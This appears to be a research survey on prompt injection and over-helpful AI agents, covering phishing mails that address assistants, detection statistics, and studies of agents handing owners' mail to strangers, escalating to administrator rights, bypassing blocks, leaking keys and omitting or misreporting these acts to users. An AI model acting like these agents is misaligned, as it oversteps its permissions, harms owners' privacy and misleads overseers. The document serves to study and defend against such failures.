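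Even a read-only assistant can write such a misleading summary, which the employee then acts on. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email hides a request that the assistant list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority. An employee who trusted the list could send the supplier's money to the attacker. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments, but this helps only if the approver checks with the supplier instead of relying on the same summary.

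In one of its examples, text planted in web documentation could lead a coding assistant to add a line to a program's login code so that it sends out users' credentials.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no case of an assistant following the hidden instructions. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, adds that hidden text may never reach the model, depending on how the mail tool extracts and prepares the message. A tool that removes invisible text first would stop this sample, but not an email like EchoLeak's, which did not depend on hidden text.

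Barracuda has a commercial interest in the threat, and its *Threat Spotlight* (2025) was already presenting prompt injection as something its products adapt to. The sample is still useful evidence because it shows that someone sending real phishing mail thought it worthwhile to include text aimed at an AI assistant.

Not all hidden text in phishing mail is an attempt at prompt injection. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) reports a separate Barracuda count of more than a million mails containing hidden harmless text. The senders added this text to make the mail look innocent to a filter. It contained no instructions for an AI assistant, so the figure is not a count of injection attempts.

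TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* describes an earlier phishing email with hidden text that closely resembled a prompt, apparently meant to slow down or mislead AI tools that sort suspicious mail. The analyst who found it was not certain that this was the attacker's aim, and said the text might be padding or a false trail.

### What Check Point's 1% is a share of

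The security firm Check Point has data closer to agents at work, drawn from the prompts that its own products inspect. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, reports that detections of long malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May that year. By May they were approaching 1% of observed prompts. Detections of short payloads stayed broadly stable.

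The 1% figure is a share of the prompts Check Point monitored, not of companies, e-mails or agents, so it doesn't mean that attackers hijacked one agent in a hundred. The report charts a median detection rate for each month without stating whether the median is taken over customers, days or something else. The chart also separates long payloads from short ones, so the 1% could be a share of long prompts only, though the text describes it as a share of everything observed.

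Check Point inferred from their length that these payloads were indirect injection, without confirming each one. A planted instruction usually arrives inside a web page or document, while a user attacking a chatbot directly tends to type something shorter. The inference is reasonable, but part of the rise could reflect growth in long prompts generally, since Check Point Research also reports that prompts came to include more outside material as companies adopted agents. If long prompts grew from 2% of all traffic to 10%, and the detector flagged the same proportion of them throughout, its detections as a share of all prompts would also rise fivefold.

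False alarms could also inflate Check Point's figure. Google and Khodayari's team both discarded many matches that only discussed prompt injection, and an agent that reads a security article would put the same phrases into a prompt. Check Point gives no false-alarm rate. A detection also shows only that suspicious text reached the point of inspection, not how the model would have responded to it.

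Check Point's figure is still useful because it comes from systems in use, which web archives don't cover. It suggests that agents are encountering more suspicious text, which may be because attackers are planting more of it or because agents are reading more.

### Why confirmed thefts are so few

One explanation is that attackers gain little from injection so far. *Notes from Underground*, by the mail-security firm Proofpoint, reports that sellers on criminal forums now offer tools for generating injected mails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Some of the samples contain instructions for an agent to send out spreadsheets or passwords. Yet Proofpoint had not seen criminals use the technique regularly or at scale. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, dates the research to July 2026 and describes several of the techniques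 as still experimental at the time. Proofpoint speculates that criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well.

Google also says activity has been low because injection used to be difficult and a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. It expects this to change as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

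However, a low success rate does not by itself explain much. Ordinary phishing fails with most recipients and is still profitable, because sending another message costs almost nothing. The crudeness of the injections Google found is better evidence, because someone who expected to make money from an injected page would presumably have copied the stronger methods researchers had already published.

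The other explanation is that thefts happen and nobody recognises them. Victims of EchoLeak or ShadowLeak would have noticed almost nothing. Investigators also can't tell from a stolen password how it was taken, so when they find an intruder using one, they may blame ordinary phishing or malware. Vendors have the best records, but they may not search them for past attacks, and the silence after the GitHub agent flaws shows that they don't always publish what they know.

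Both explanations can be true, for different kinds of attack. A mass campaign would have to put its text into many mailboxes or pages, where firms such as Barracuda, Proofpoint and Google are looking for it and would benefit from announcing it. They had not found one by the dates of their reports, which is good evidence that large-scale theft by injection was not yet common. It is much weaker evidence that no attacker is sending a single, carefully worded mail to one company. Such a mail would match no list of known phrases and might be read only by the assistant.

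## The Agents of Chaos and Agent Meltdowns studies of over-helpful agents

An agent can give away private data even when nobody has hidden an instruction in anything it reads. "Agents of Chaos", published in February 2026, describes how people openly asked agents for their owners' files and mail, and often got them. "Agent Meltdowns", published in May, describes tests with no attacker, in which agents ran into ordinary errors during ordinary tasks and most did something unsafe to get round them. Both groups of researchers suspect that the way developers train models to be helpful is partly to blame.

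"Helpful" can mean three things here. An agent may follow instructions readily, as any useful agent must. It may defer to whoever is asking, without considering whether that person has a right to ask. It may also persist with a task when it should stop and report that it can't finish. The February study is mainly about deference and the May study about persistence.

### Six agents and their owners

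In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks on OpenClaw, the assistant whose logs Eye Security had tested. Each agent had its own isolated machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions. Anyone else who wrote to it was a non-owner. The agent's instructions named the owner, but the agent had to judge what non-owners were allowed to ask of it. Twenty researchers then tried to make the agents misbehave, mostly by talking to them.

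Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out whether serious failures could happen, not how often. They describe eleven cases in which agents failed and five in which attempts to make them fail were largely unsuccessful. They did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so their cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate for these agents or for others.

### A request for other people's mail

Natalie Shapira asked the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, to run commands, list and transfer files, and disclose emails. A colleague owned both agents, but they did most of what Shapira asked, even when a request had no clear reason and did nothing for the owner. When another researcher asked Doug to arrange a meeting with the owner, Doug refused, but revealed the owner's private email address while doing so.

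The largest disclosure came from Ash, a Kimi agent belonging to Chris Wendler. Aditya Ratan Jannali, who was not its owner, complained that Ash had not dealt with several emails. Ash's mail program was failing, so Ash apologised, found another mail tool and answered a test message. Jannali also accused Ash of disregarding privacy, and Ash apologised for that too.

The next conversation was in a private channel, where Ash had no memory of the earlier one until Jannali pasted it in. Jannali claimed to be running late because of the mail failure and asked for a list of the affected messages. Ash listed four, all from Jannali. Jannali then mentioned related emails from colleagues, and Ash offered to search for them if Jannali provided names or addresses. Jannali provided neither and asked for a table of everything that had arrived since the previous day.

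Ash produced a file with the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with Jannali. When Jannali asked for the text as well, Ash returned the contents of nine unrelated emails.

Ash's first list was correct, so it roughly knew which emails Jannali should see. It dropped that limit when the wider request seemed like a convenience for someone who was in a hurry and whom it had already let down. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents refused only requests that looked overtly suspicious, such as one to transfer their configuration files. A person who wants somebody else's mail can avoid looking suspicious because listing and summarising mail is part of such an agent's normal work.

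The agents sometimes disagreed about what looked suspicious. Shapira separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. Both had the same owner and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so a difference between models can't explain the result. Differences in their earlier conversations may explain it, or it may have been chance. Doug later warned Mira in a shared channel that Shapira's requests followed a pattern, and Mira replied that it would stop complying with them.

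### Personal details inside ordinary emails

Another test concerned information that nobody had marked as secret. The researchers set up an agent called Jarvis for an invented owner and filled the mailbox with everyday emails. One exchange about returning some shoes contained the owner's bank account number and Social Security number. A letter to a friend mentioned a health problem and a new relationship.

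Jannali approached Jarvis as a stranger working on a project with the owner and asked for a list of recent emails before a deadline. Jarvis listed six. When Jannali asked for their text, Jarvis returned the shoe correspondence, including both numbers. Jannali then asked Jarvis to check whether it had missed anything, and it expanded the list to eighteen conversations, including the one with the letter.

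Jarvis had refused a direct request for the Social Security number. It had also declined to email such information while the researchers were preparing the test, so they had to send it themselves. Yet it did not treat the number as sensitive when someone asked to read an email that contained it.

Software that scanned outgoing messages for bank and identity numbers would probably have caught the shoe correspondence. It would have been less useful for the letter, because news about someone's health has no fixed format. Letting only the owner read this mailbox through Jarvis would have been simpler.

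Jannali, an outsider, got Jarvis to disclose the owner's mail, but Jarvis refused to change a bank account number in the stored emails. It kept refusing despite several arguments that its access to the mail server's files entitled it to make the change.

### Open requests and hidden instructions

These disclosures resemble indirect prompt injection because the agent used its owner's access for someone who had none. Hardy's compiler misused its access to the billing file in the same way. In both kinds of attack, the agent also judges a request mostly by its content, and an attacker can easily make a request for private data look harmless.

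But Jannali's instructions reached Ash as messages from a person on Discord, where Ash was supposed to talk to people, and were not disguised as data. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could have answered them, because they were instructions. Ash's mistake was about Jannali's authority to give them.

Every Discord account has a fixed identifier, so the software around Ash could have withheld the mailbox whenever the speaker was not Wendler. Ash itself used the identifier once, when a researcher changed their display name to "Chris" in a channel where Ash had already refused them. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the same false name and deleted the files that held its memory and settings. A software check would have worked the same way in both channels. It would do less against an injected email that Ash read while working for Wendler, because the person in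 the conversation would be the real owner.

Someone who asks an agent openly also needs no separate way to send data out. The EchoLeak researchers had to find a Microsoft service that would pass the data on, whereas Ash answered the person who had asked. Jannali could also see each reply and adjust the next message, which the sender of a planted email usually can't do.

Shapira and colleagues also tried hidden instructions, with mixed results. One agent refused to spread encoded instructions, ignored others written inside an image, and detected more than fourteen attempts to imitate system settings or administrator tags. But Ash agreed to work with a non-owner on a document of rules for the Discord server, and saved a link to it in its memory. The non-owner, who could still edit the document, later added rules that led Ash to remove people from the server and try to persuade other agents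 to shut down. Ash also shared the document with another agent without being asked.

The agent that refused rejected text that looked like an attack, while Ash followed a document it had helped to write. This matches the mail cases, in which a request succeeded when it fitted the agent's ordinary work. The comparison is loose, though, because Shapira and colleagues did not try both methods on the same agent under the same conditions.

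### Seven ordinary errors

In the *Agents of Chaos* cases, someone was trying to make the agent misbehave. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) studies accidental meltdowns, which it defines as unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to a harmless error, with no hostile input. The agents worked in containers, isolated environments in which the researchers could hide files or make a website appear to return an error. The agents could still reach most of the real internet.

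The team used seven errors. The last column gives the share of runs in which an agent planned, attempted or carried out at least one act of medium or high severity.

| Error | User's request | Obstacle | Runs with such an act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing file | Summarise a local file | The file did not exist | 80.6% |
| Missing dependency | Run a script | The script needed software that was absent | 10.6% |
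| Permission denied | Summarise a local file | The agent's account could not read it | 80.0% |
| Protected file | Report one value from a file | Reading it required administrator rights | 89.4% |
| Missing web page | Analyse data at a web address | The site returned a "not found" error | 69.5% |
| Incomplete page | Report details from a web page | The page arrived without those details | 14.4% |
| Rate limit | Analyse data at a web address | The site refused further requests for now | 91.7% |

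These figures cover 1,920 runs with four agent programs: OpenAI's Codex, Magentic-One, HAL Generalist Agent and Claw Code. GPT-5 powered 912 of them. The rest used five other OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.20. A pilot with Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code added 80 runs on four of the errors, for a total of 2,000.

### What the researchers counted as unsafe

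Jha and colleagues sorted unsafe acts into thirteen types in five broad groups. An agent might search far beyond its task, mislead the user about the result, contact other people, weaken or bypass a security limit, or gain access to protected information. Language models proposed categories from the GPT-5 runs, and people revised them. GPT-5.4 mini then labelled each run, recording how severe each act was, whether the agent had planned, attempted or completed it, and whether the agent's final answer disclosed it.

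In a check of 260 acts, the labels matched experts' judgements 96.5% of the time on the type of act and 89.2% of the time on its severity. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also labelled 82% of a sample of 150 meltdown runs as meltdowns. The exact percentages therefore depend somewhat on which model does the labelling.

They also depend on a broad definition of "unsafe". A plan could count even if the agent never carried it out, and so could advice to the user to loosen a file's permissions. A wide enough search of a website for a page that had moved could be rated medium severity. Many users would welcome some of this behavior.

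Disclosure of private content is a narrower category and closer to a leak. GPT-5 agents disclosed private content 104 times in 912 runs, but 45 of those cases came from the protected-file test, in which the user had asked for the protected value. The researchers class reading the value with administrator rights as serious. A user who asked for a value on their own machine might not object, although they might have wanted the agent to ask first.

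### What happened in 2,000 runs

In 1,297 of the 2,000 runs (64.85%), the agent planned or did at least one thing that the researchers rated medium or high. These runs contained two such acts on average. Over two-fifths of all runs involved the missing web page, but giving the seven errors in the table equal weight only lowers the overall figure to about 62%.

Agents disclosed only 51% of these acts in their final answers. Some of the undisclosed acts were abandoned plans or failed attempts, which a short answer might reasonably omit. But agents also left out 41% of the acts they had carried out, so a user who read only the answer would often not have known there was anything to undo.

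The comparison with error-free runs is the most convincing part of the study. Jha and colleagues gave agents the same tasks without the errors, applied the same labels to 406 successful runs, and found one act of medium severity and none of high severity. The rate of harmful acts was 0.41 per thousand steps without errors and 66.8 per thousand with them. The labelling model therefore rarely flagged normal work, and the errors caused most of the unsafe behaviour.

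The error-free check covers only successful runs, so it would miss any unsafe behavior by an agent that failed for an unplanned reason. But such behavior would be another case of an agent reacting badly to an obstacle, so it would not change the conclusion much.

More reasoning did not prevent meltdowns in GPT-5, which occurred at all four effort levels tested. These levels control how much the model works through a problem before acting. Some acts, such as gaining administrator rights and getting around a website's limits, generally became more common as effort increased. A model that thinks longer about how to finish a task may find more ways to do it, including ways its user would have forbidden.

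The agents also did some of this outside the simulation. In a trial run, GPT-5.2 failed to find a text file on a researcher's website, then collected every text file from that person's public code projects. One was a safety test containing requests for help with biological weapons. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security. The team removed that website from the study. In the main tests, the agents' emails went to a simulated mail tool, so no strangers received them.

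### Secrets exposed without an attacker

In one run, this behaviour exposed the researchers' own OpenAI key. The user asked Magentic-One, running GPT-5.4, for a single value from a protected file, and the system denied access. The agent then searched the machine, read an administrator log and found that it could use administrator rights. It listed its environment variables, which included both the requested value and the key. Agents in Guan's GitHub attacks also leaked keys from their environment variables.

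The agent gave the user only the value, but by then the key was in the model's context and in the record of the run, where anyone with access to it could read the key. If an outsider's text had also been in the context, instructions in that text could have led the model to send out the live key.

The press report *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a similar accident during a routine code review. A coding assistant reportedly could not find its configuration file, read all the computer's environment variables and leaked working passwords.

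Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, describes the largest known leak of this kind, in which more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations appeared in public projects on GitHub. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, notes that the images included billing records. Developers had asked coding agents to attach screenshots to proposed changes, but GitHub's command-line program couldn't attach images. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains that the agents instead created public projects for the images and linked to them from the private change.

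Glow sells security software and so has a commercial interest in the finding, but it reproduced the behaviour in a laboratory, and anyone can inspect a public project. The reproduction shows how agents could have published the images on their own initiative, but it doesn't prove that they did so in every case, since some developers may have told them to. Companies had little chance of noticing, because 93% of the cases were in employees' personal accounts, and because tools that search for leaked passwords don't read images.

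Another security firm, Cyberhaven, tested five models on simulated business tasks that involved publishing material. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that the models disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 tasks. These agents had permission to publish outside the company, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that can only prepare a draft.

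Some accidents don't fit well under either deference or persistence. eve.gd's *claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) describes a developer whose instruction file told Claude not to read a file of secrets. Claude read it anyway, which sent the contents to the provider's servers. No stranger had asked it to, so the problem was a failure to follow the user's own instruction. Blocking access to the file in software would have been more reliable than the instruction.

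In other cases the model made no relevant decision. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in copies of a Claude Code settings file that developers had published, and 1,160 more in related places. Claude Code stored them there to remember what a developer had already approved, and a more cautious model would not have changed how the program saved that file.

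### Deference and persistence as separate problems

In the meltdown tests, only the user gave the agent instructions, and the user was entitled to give them, so checking the speaker's identity would have stopped none of the 1,297 meltdowns. Ash, by contrast, didn't have to work around anything to disclose the 124 emails, because it had a working mail tool and permission to use it. A rule to stop at the first obstacle would not have protected the emails.

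OpenClaw lets agents schedule their own work and continue without a prompt, but the agents in the February study rarely did so and tended to ask people for detailed instructions. Faults in the scheduling software may partly explain this, though the pattern continued after Shapira and colleagues fixed the software. An agent can therefore be too ready to obey a stranger without being inclined to keep working unprompted.

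The two tendencies can still combine. Shapira sent Ash an invented password, asked it to keep the password secret from its owner, Wendler, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, so it kept looking for another way and eventually raised the possibility of resetting the whole mail account. It asked Shapira twice to confirm, but never asked Wendler, and then wiped its own mail set-up.

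The agent reported the secret as deleted, although the email was still on the provider's server, and Wendler had to reinstall the mail software. The agent could have saved the mail set-up either by consulting Wendler instead of simply complying, or by reporting that it couldn't delete one message instead of continuing to try.

Jha and colleagues also tested persistence more directly in their pilot with Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code has a mode that prompts the model to continue until it reaches a stated goal. They ran the same tasks 40 times in this mode and 40 times without it. With the mode on, medium- or high-severity acts rose from 39 to 52, and those that succeeded rose from 26 to 35.

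In one run, Claude was looking for data that did not exist when it found that a website was blocked. It stopped and wrote a note about the problem. The goal mode then prompted it to continue, and it bypassed the block and saved the method where later sessions could read it. In its final answer, Claude disclosed the bypass but not that it had saved the instructions.

The size of the increase is uncertain because the pilot is small and one run can produce several acts. But both conditions used the same model, so this is better evidence about persistence than a comparison between models. In a press report, *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, Udinmwen (2026) similarly writes that coding agents ran untrusted scripts twice as often after being told that they would be replaced if they failed.

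Limiting the number of steps is a crude remedy. Meltdown runs were longer than other runs with errors, so Jha and colleagues calculated the effect of a limit. Stopping every agent after five steps would have prevented 50% of the meltdowns but also cut short 36% of the successful error-free runs. A limit of ten would have prevented only 20% of the meltdowns and cut short 11% of the successful error-free runs. Removing spare administrator rights or blocking new public projects would disrupt less legitimate work, because most tasks don't require those rights or a new public project.

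Persistence can also help an attacker, because an agent that can't find a file starts reading other files and web pages, any of which could contain an outsider's instructions. Jha and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which hostile error messages worked well as prompt injections. Tenet's fake Sentry reports were messages of this kind.

### Is training for helpfulness the cause?

Developers commonly train a model by rewarding answers that people or other models prefer, and helpfulness is one of the qualities they reward. Jha and colleagues write that agents "appear to be optimized for helpfulness and task completion" without enough limits on how they recover from errors. Shapira and colleagues suggest a similar cause for the concessions Ash made after naming a researcher in a public post without permission. The researcher rejected each apology as inadequate, and Ash made larger concessions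 until it agreed to leave the server.

Shapira and colleagues call this explanation a hypothesis in their discussion, but they state more firmly in their account of the case that Ash's training became the means of exploiting it. The case fits the hypothesis, because Ash responded to distress by offering more each time. But Ash also refused to delete its whole memory, and it agreed to stay as soon as Wendler intervened. Training to please whoever is upset would not by itself explain why Ash stopped where it did.

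Neither group varied the training. Every model in both studies had been through some training of this kind, so neither study could compare a model with a less helpful version of it. Jha and colleagues compared several OpenAI models and found that five of the thirteen types of unsafe act became steadily more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. But those models also differ in ability, data and much else, and a newer model may attempt more unsafe workarounds because it can think of more.

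Several results show that training can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5 behaved differently in different agent programs. In HAL it accounted for 111 of the 192 cases of contacting or preparing to contact outsiders, and in Codex it accounted for 94 of the 110 false or unsupported claims. The type of error mattered even more, with rates from about 11% to 92% across the same models. Doug and Mira gave different answers to the same request. In LogJack's controls, Llama ran fewer dangerous commands on harmless logs when Shah pushed it to act.

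Training may still contribute by making agents inclined to continue or comply, while the software and the situation determine what they do next. Shapira and colleagues offer another explanation that doesn't depend on agents being too helpful. Their agents had no reliable record of whom they served, who else was involved and what each person was entitled to know. Without that record, even an agent trained to be quite reluctant to share mail could give it away if the request appeared to come from its owner.

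A proper test would train copies of one model to different degrees of helpfulness and give them all the same tools and tasks. It must measure deference and persistence separately, because training might reduce one without changing the other. Experiments on models' internal workings that study compliance and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is speaking, come closer to such a test than either study does.

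## Why models obey text from the wrong source

A language model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant. If someone asks it what one plus one is, it may write another arithmetic question instead of answering. To correct this, developers train the model further on conversations in which the assistant does what the user asks, and reward the answers that people prefer. Agents depend on this training, because a model that didn't act on requests couldn't forward an email for its owner.

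Training teaches models much less about whose requests to follow. In an ordinary conversation, the request comes from the user, carries the user's label and sounds like something a user would write. A model can earn its reward by acting on text with the user's label or by acting on anything that sounds like a request. These two habits lead to different behavior only when a request appears elsewhere, such as in an e-mail the agent has fetched. A model that rarely encountered this case in training may have learned the second habit.

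*When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that in ordinary conversations, assistants almost always obey the operator's instructions. A model trained on these conversations learns to give operators and users more weight than tool output, even if its developers never planned this.

### Teaching a ranking of sources

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) proposes training models directly to rank instructions by their source. The paper compares existing models to a computer on which every program runs with full administrator rights. Its ranking puts the operator's messages above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returns.

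A model can't ignore every instruction below the top rank. A car-sales assistant should speak Spanish if a customer asks, because the request fits its job, but it should refuse to sell the customer a car for a dollar. Wallace and colleagues note that a model that never followed lower-ranked instructions would resist injection but would be much worse at following instructions in general.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" uses training examples with both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, it splits a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and places them at different ranks. The model must give the same answer as it would to the whole request. When instructions conflict, the model must answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. A second model, rewarded for misleading the first, plants instructions in search results.

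The researchers treated every instruction in a tool's output as one to ignore. That suits an agent looking up a basketball score, but it works less well for a coding agent, because a developer may ask it to carry out the steps in a bug report. The agent then has to work out which instructions in the tool's output the user has adopted, and Tenet's fake error reports exploited that judgement.

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo this way improved by 63% its defence against attempts to extract the operator's instructions. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

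Other researchers have since varied the method. SecAlign, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues published in 2025, uses preference optimisation. It trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that does the user's task over the one that obeys the injected instruction. Ye and colleagues group it with attempts to make the source of a passage stand out more inside the model. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and treats violations near the top as more serious.

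The fullest results for a recent commercial model again come from OpenAI. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini on thousands of small conflicts between messages of different rank. A high-ranked message sets a simple rule, such as answering only yes or no. An attacking model then writes a lower-ranked message meant to make GPT-5 Mini break the rule, and a short program checks whether it did.

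OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) explains why the tasks are simple. A model may fail a hard task even if it understood the ranking, and another model used as a grader may make mistakes. A model may also learn that refusing everything earns a good score, so Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure.

| Measure | GPT-5 Mini before | After training |
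|---|---|---|
| Resisted OpenAI's fixed set of injection attacks | 44% | 100% |
| Resisted attacks in CyberSecEval 2, a public test | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Score against OpenAI's older o1 model in chat | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The attacks behind the perfect score in the first row did not change in response to the model. The human attackers, 127 remote workers offered a cash bounty for success, could revise their attempts. They still succeeded on 11.7% of the tasks, though they made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against the original. Their tasks were rank conflicts, such as getting the model to reveal a password, so this figure does not measure how often an e-mail would hijack an agent.

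Training a model on a ranking can also teach it to distrust text only in a particular place. *TRACER* (2026) describes a model that had learned to resist malicious follow-up messages in a conversation. When the same attacks arrived in a retrieved document, their success rate rose from 18% to 53%. Training a small Qwen model on attacks in several places worked better, cutting the success rate of attacks in retrieved documents from 65.5% to 6.1% on a set of maths problems. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which the ranking proved brittle in commercial models too.

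### Measuring who a model takes to be speaking

When a model obeys a planted e-mail, it may have mistaken the text for the user's, or it may have recognised the text as tool output and obeyed anyway. The model behaves the same way in both cases, so Ye and colleagues looked inside it to distinguish them in their March 2026 study of role confusion.

A model processes text in layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's internal state. The researchers took passages of ordinary web text and labeled each one in turn as operator text, user text, model reasoning, model answer and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify a passage's label from the internal state. Because the words were identical under every label, the probe could learn only from the label's effect on that state.

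They next labelled user text from 200 real conversations as tool output, so that the label and style disagreed, and gave it to the probe. If the label determined how the model represented the text, the probe should have reported tool output almost every time. Instead, across four open models, it gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88%, and tool output never exceeded 20%.

The probe had no chance to learn what users sound like. It responded to style because the models represent "labelled as the user" and "sounds like the user" in much the same way, and style has the stronger effect when the two conflict. The probe also registers a passage less strongly as the operator's the later it comes in the context, even when the passage has a genuine operator label. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is why long operator instructions become less effective towards the end.

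The measure also predicted which attacks would work. The researchers made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a private file, keeping the request the same and varying how they presented it. Before the model wrote anything, they recorded how strongly the probe attributed the request to the user. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest readings and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

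That is a correlation, and making a request look like the user's might also help it succeed in some other way. A separate experiment on requests for forbidden content gives better evidence of cause. When the researchers reworded attack text so that it made the same argument but no longer sounded like a trusted role, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The rewording may also have made the text less persuasive, but probably not enough to explain so large a drop.

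Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injection mainly by recognising familiar attacks, which would explain why they do well on fixed tests but badly against attackers who keep changing their methods. The EchoLeak mail, for example, did not resemble a familiar attack. This kind of resistance can also get in the user's way, since a model that treats every request to upload a file as suspicious will sometimes refuse its owner's requests.

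### Flipping the outcome inside Qwen3-4B

Wen, Liu and colleagues looked for the stage of processing at which a model becomes committed to obeying (*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, September 2026). They mainly studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers. They assigned it the role of customer-service assistant for an invented company, then gave it 300 test queries, many of which tried to make it abandon that role.

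The model obeyed the attack in some runs and resisted it in others. For each layer, the researchers averaged the internal states from the runs in which it resisted. They then reran a prompt that the model had obeyed, replaced that layer's state at the prompt's last token with the average, and let the remaining layers run as usual. The prompt still contained the same attack, so if the model now refused, the replacement had caused the change.

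Replacing the model's state in the first 18 layers had little effect. The effect rose sharply from layer 19, and at layer 24 about nine in ten outcomes flipped. Using random numbers of the same overall size instead flipped far fewer. Yet a simple classifier could distinguish attacks from harmless questions at the first layer, so information about the attack was present many layers before replacing the state had much effect on the answer.

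For prompts that produced obedience on one run and resistance on another, the replacement at layer 24 raised the rate of resistance from 57% to 93%. This rules out the possibility that the replacement merely imported the subject of another, easier prompt. The signal builds up in earlier layers, and replacing it works best at layer 24, but Wen and colleagues don't claim that layer 24 makes the decision.

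The method is limited as a basis for a defence because the average came from runs in which the model refused. Applying it may therefore make the model refuse without correcting its view of who is speaking. An agent summarising an e-mail that contains a planted instruction should still finish the summary, so refusing the whole job would also be a failure.

All those attacks came in the user's own message. The method seemed to stop working when the researchers moved the instructions into simulated search results. They wrote 600 prompts on 300 topics, and the model obeyed the injected instructions in 150 of them. Replacing the model's state with the average from runs where it resisted stopped at most 43.3% of these 150 attacks, and replacing it with random numbers stopped exactly as many.

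The average was at fault because it combined runs about hundreds of different subjects, so most of the difference between it and any single run came from the subject rather than from resistance. The researchers therefore took the average from the direct attacks, where resistance stood out clearly, and tested it on a separate set of 60 indirect prompts. It flipped 95.5% of the cases in which the model had obeyed, while the average from that set's own resistant runs flipped 15.9% of the same cases at the same layer. These two figures are the fair comparison, because the 43.3% came from a different set of prompts.

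Direct and indirect injection therefore seem to pass through a similar late stage in this model, at least when it gives a single answer. But when Wen and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on simulated agent tasks with poisoned tool output, replacing one internal state worked no better than using random numbers at any layer. They think an agent's decision forms over several steps, so no single replacement controls it. Even for single answers, the flip rate fell to about 12% on a more varied public collection of attacks.

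Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) report a result in *Readable Before Actionable* that at first seems to contradict Ye's. They gave models the same command in two settings. The user asked the model either to carry out the command or to summarize a note that contained it. A probe distinguished the two settings in Qwen and Llama models with a score of about 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when the quotation marks pointed to the wrong answer.

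So a model can hold usable information about whether a command is an instruction or material to work on. But in these tests every command sat inside the user's own message, and the user's wording around it determined which it was. Ye and colleagues instead tested whether a model still relies on a label placed by software when the text under it sounds like it came from someone else. A model could easily do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second.

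Yu and colleagues also found that this information does not always control behaviour. In controlled tests, changing the internal state along the direction that separates instructions from data altered which tool Qwen chose in 82% to 98% of cases at layers 18 to 22, and in none at layer 16 or the earlier layers they tested. On simulated attacks through Slack, a workplace chat program, changing the state along the same direction left the attack success rate near its initial 34.6%. A direction derived from successful and failed Slack attacks cut the rate to 21.2%, but such directions worked poorly on attacks that arrived by other routes. *TRACER*'s model also worked poorly when attacks moved from a follow-up message to a document. A fix that works for chat messages may do little for mail, so a developer has to test it on each route.

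### Are agreeable models easier to hijack?

Training a model to be an assistant can make it less likely overall to obey injected instructions. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with the version that had only learned to predict text. The text-prediction model obeyed 65% of the attacks, and the assistant obeyed 28%. Assistant training probably taught the model both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, so the comparison can't show whether training for helpfulness alone makes models easier to hijack.

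Deference shows a similar pattern. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether 56 open models would drop a correct answer when the prompt pushed a false one. In 17 of 23 matched pairs, the assistant version resisted the pressure better than the version without assistant training. All but one of the exceptions had four billion parameters or fewer. Sycophancy is usually attributed to training on human feedback, but *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) finds this explanation less settled than people assume. One earlier study found sycophancy in models before any such training, but the result did not hold for OpenAI's models.

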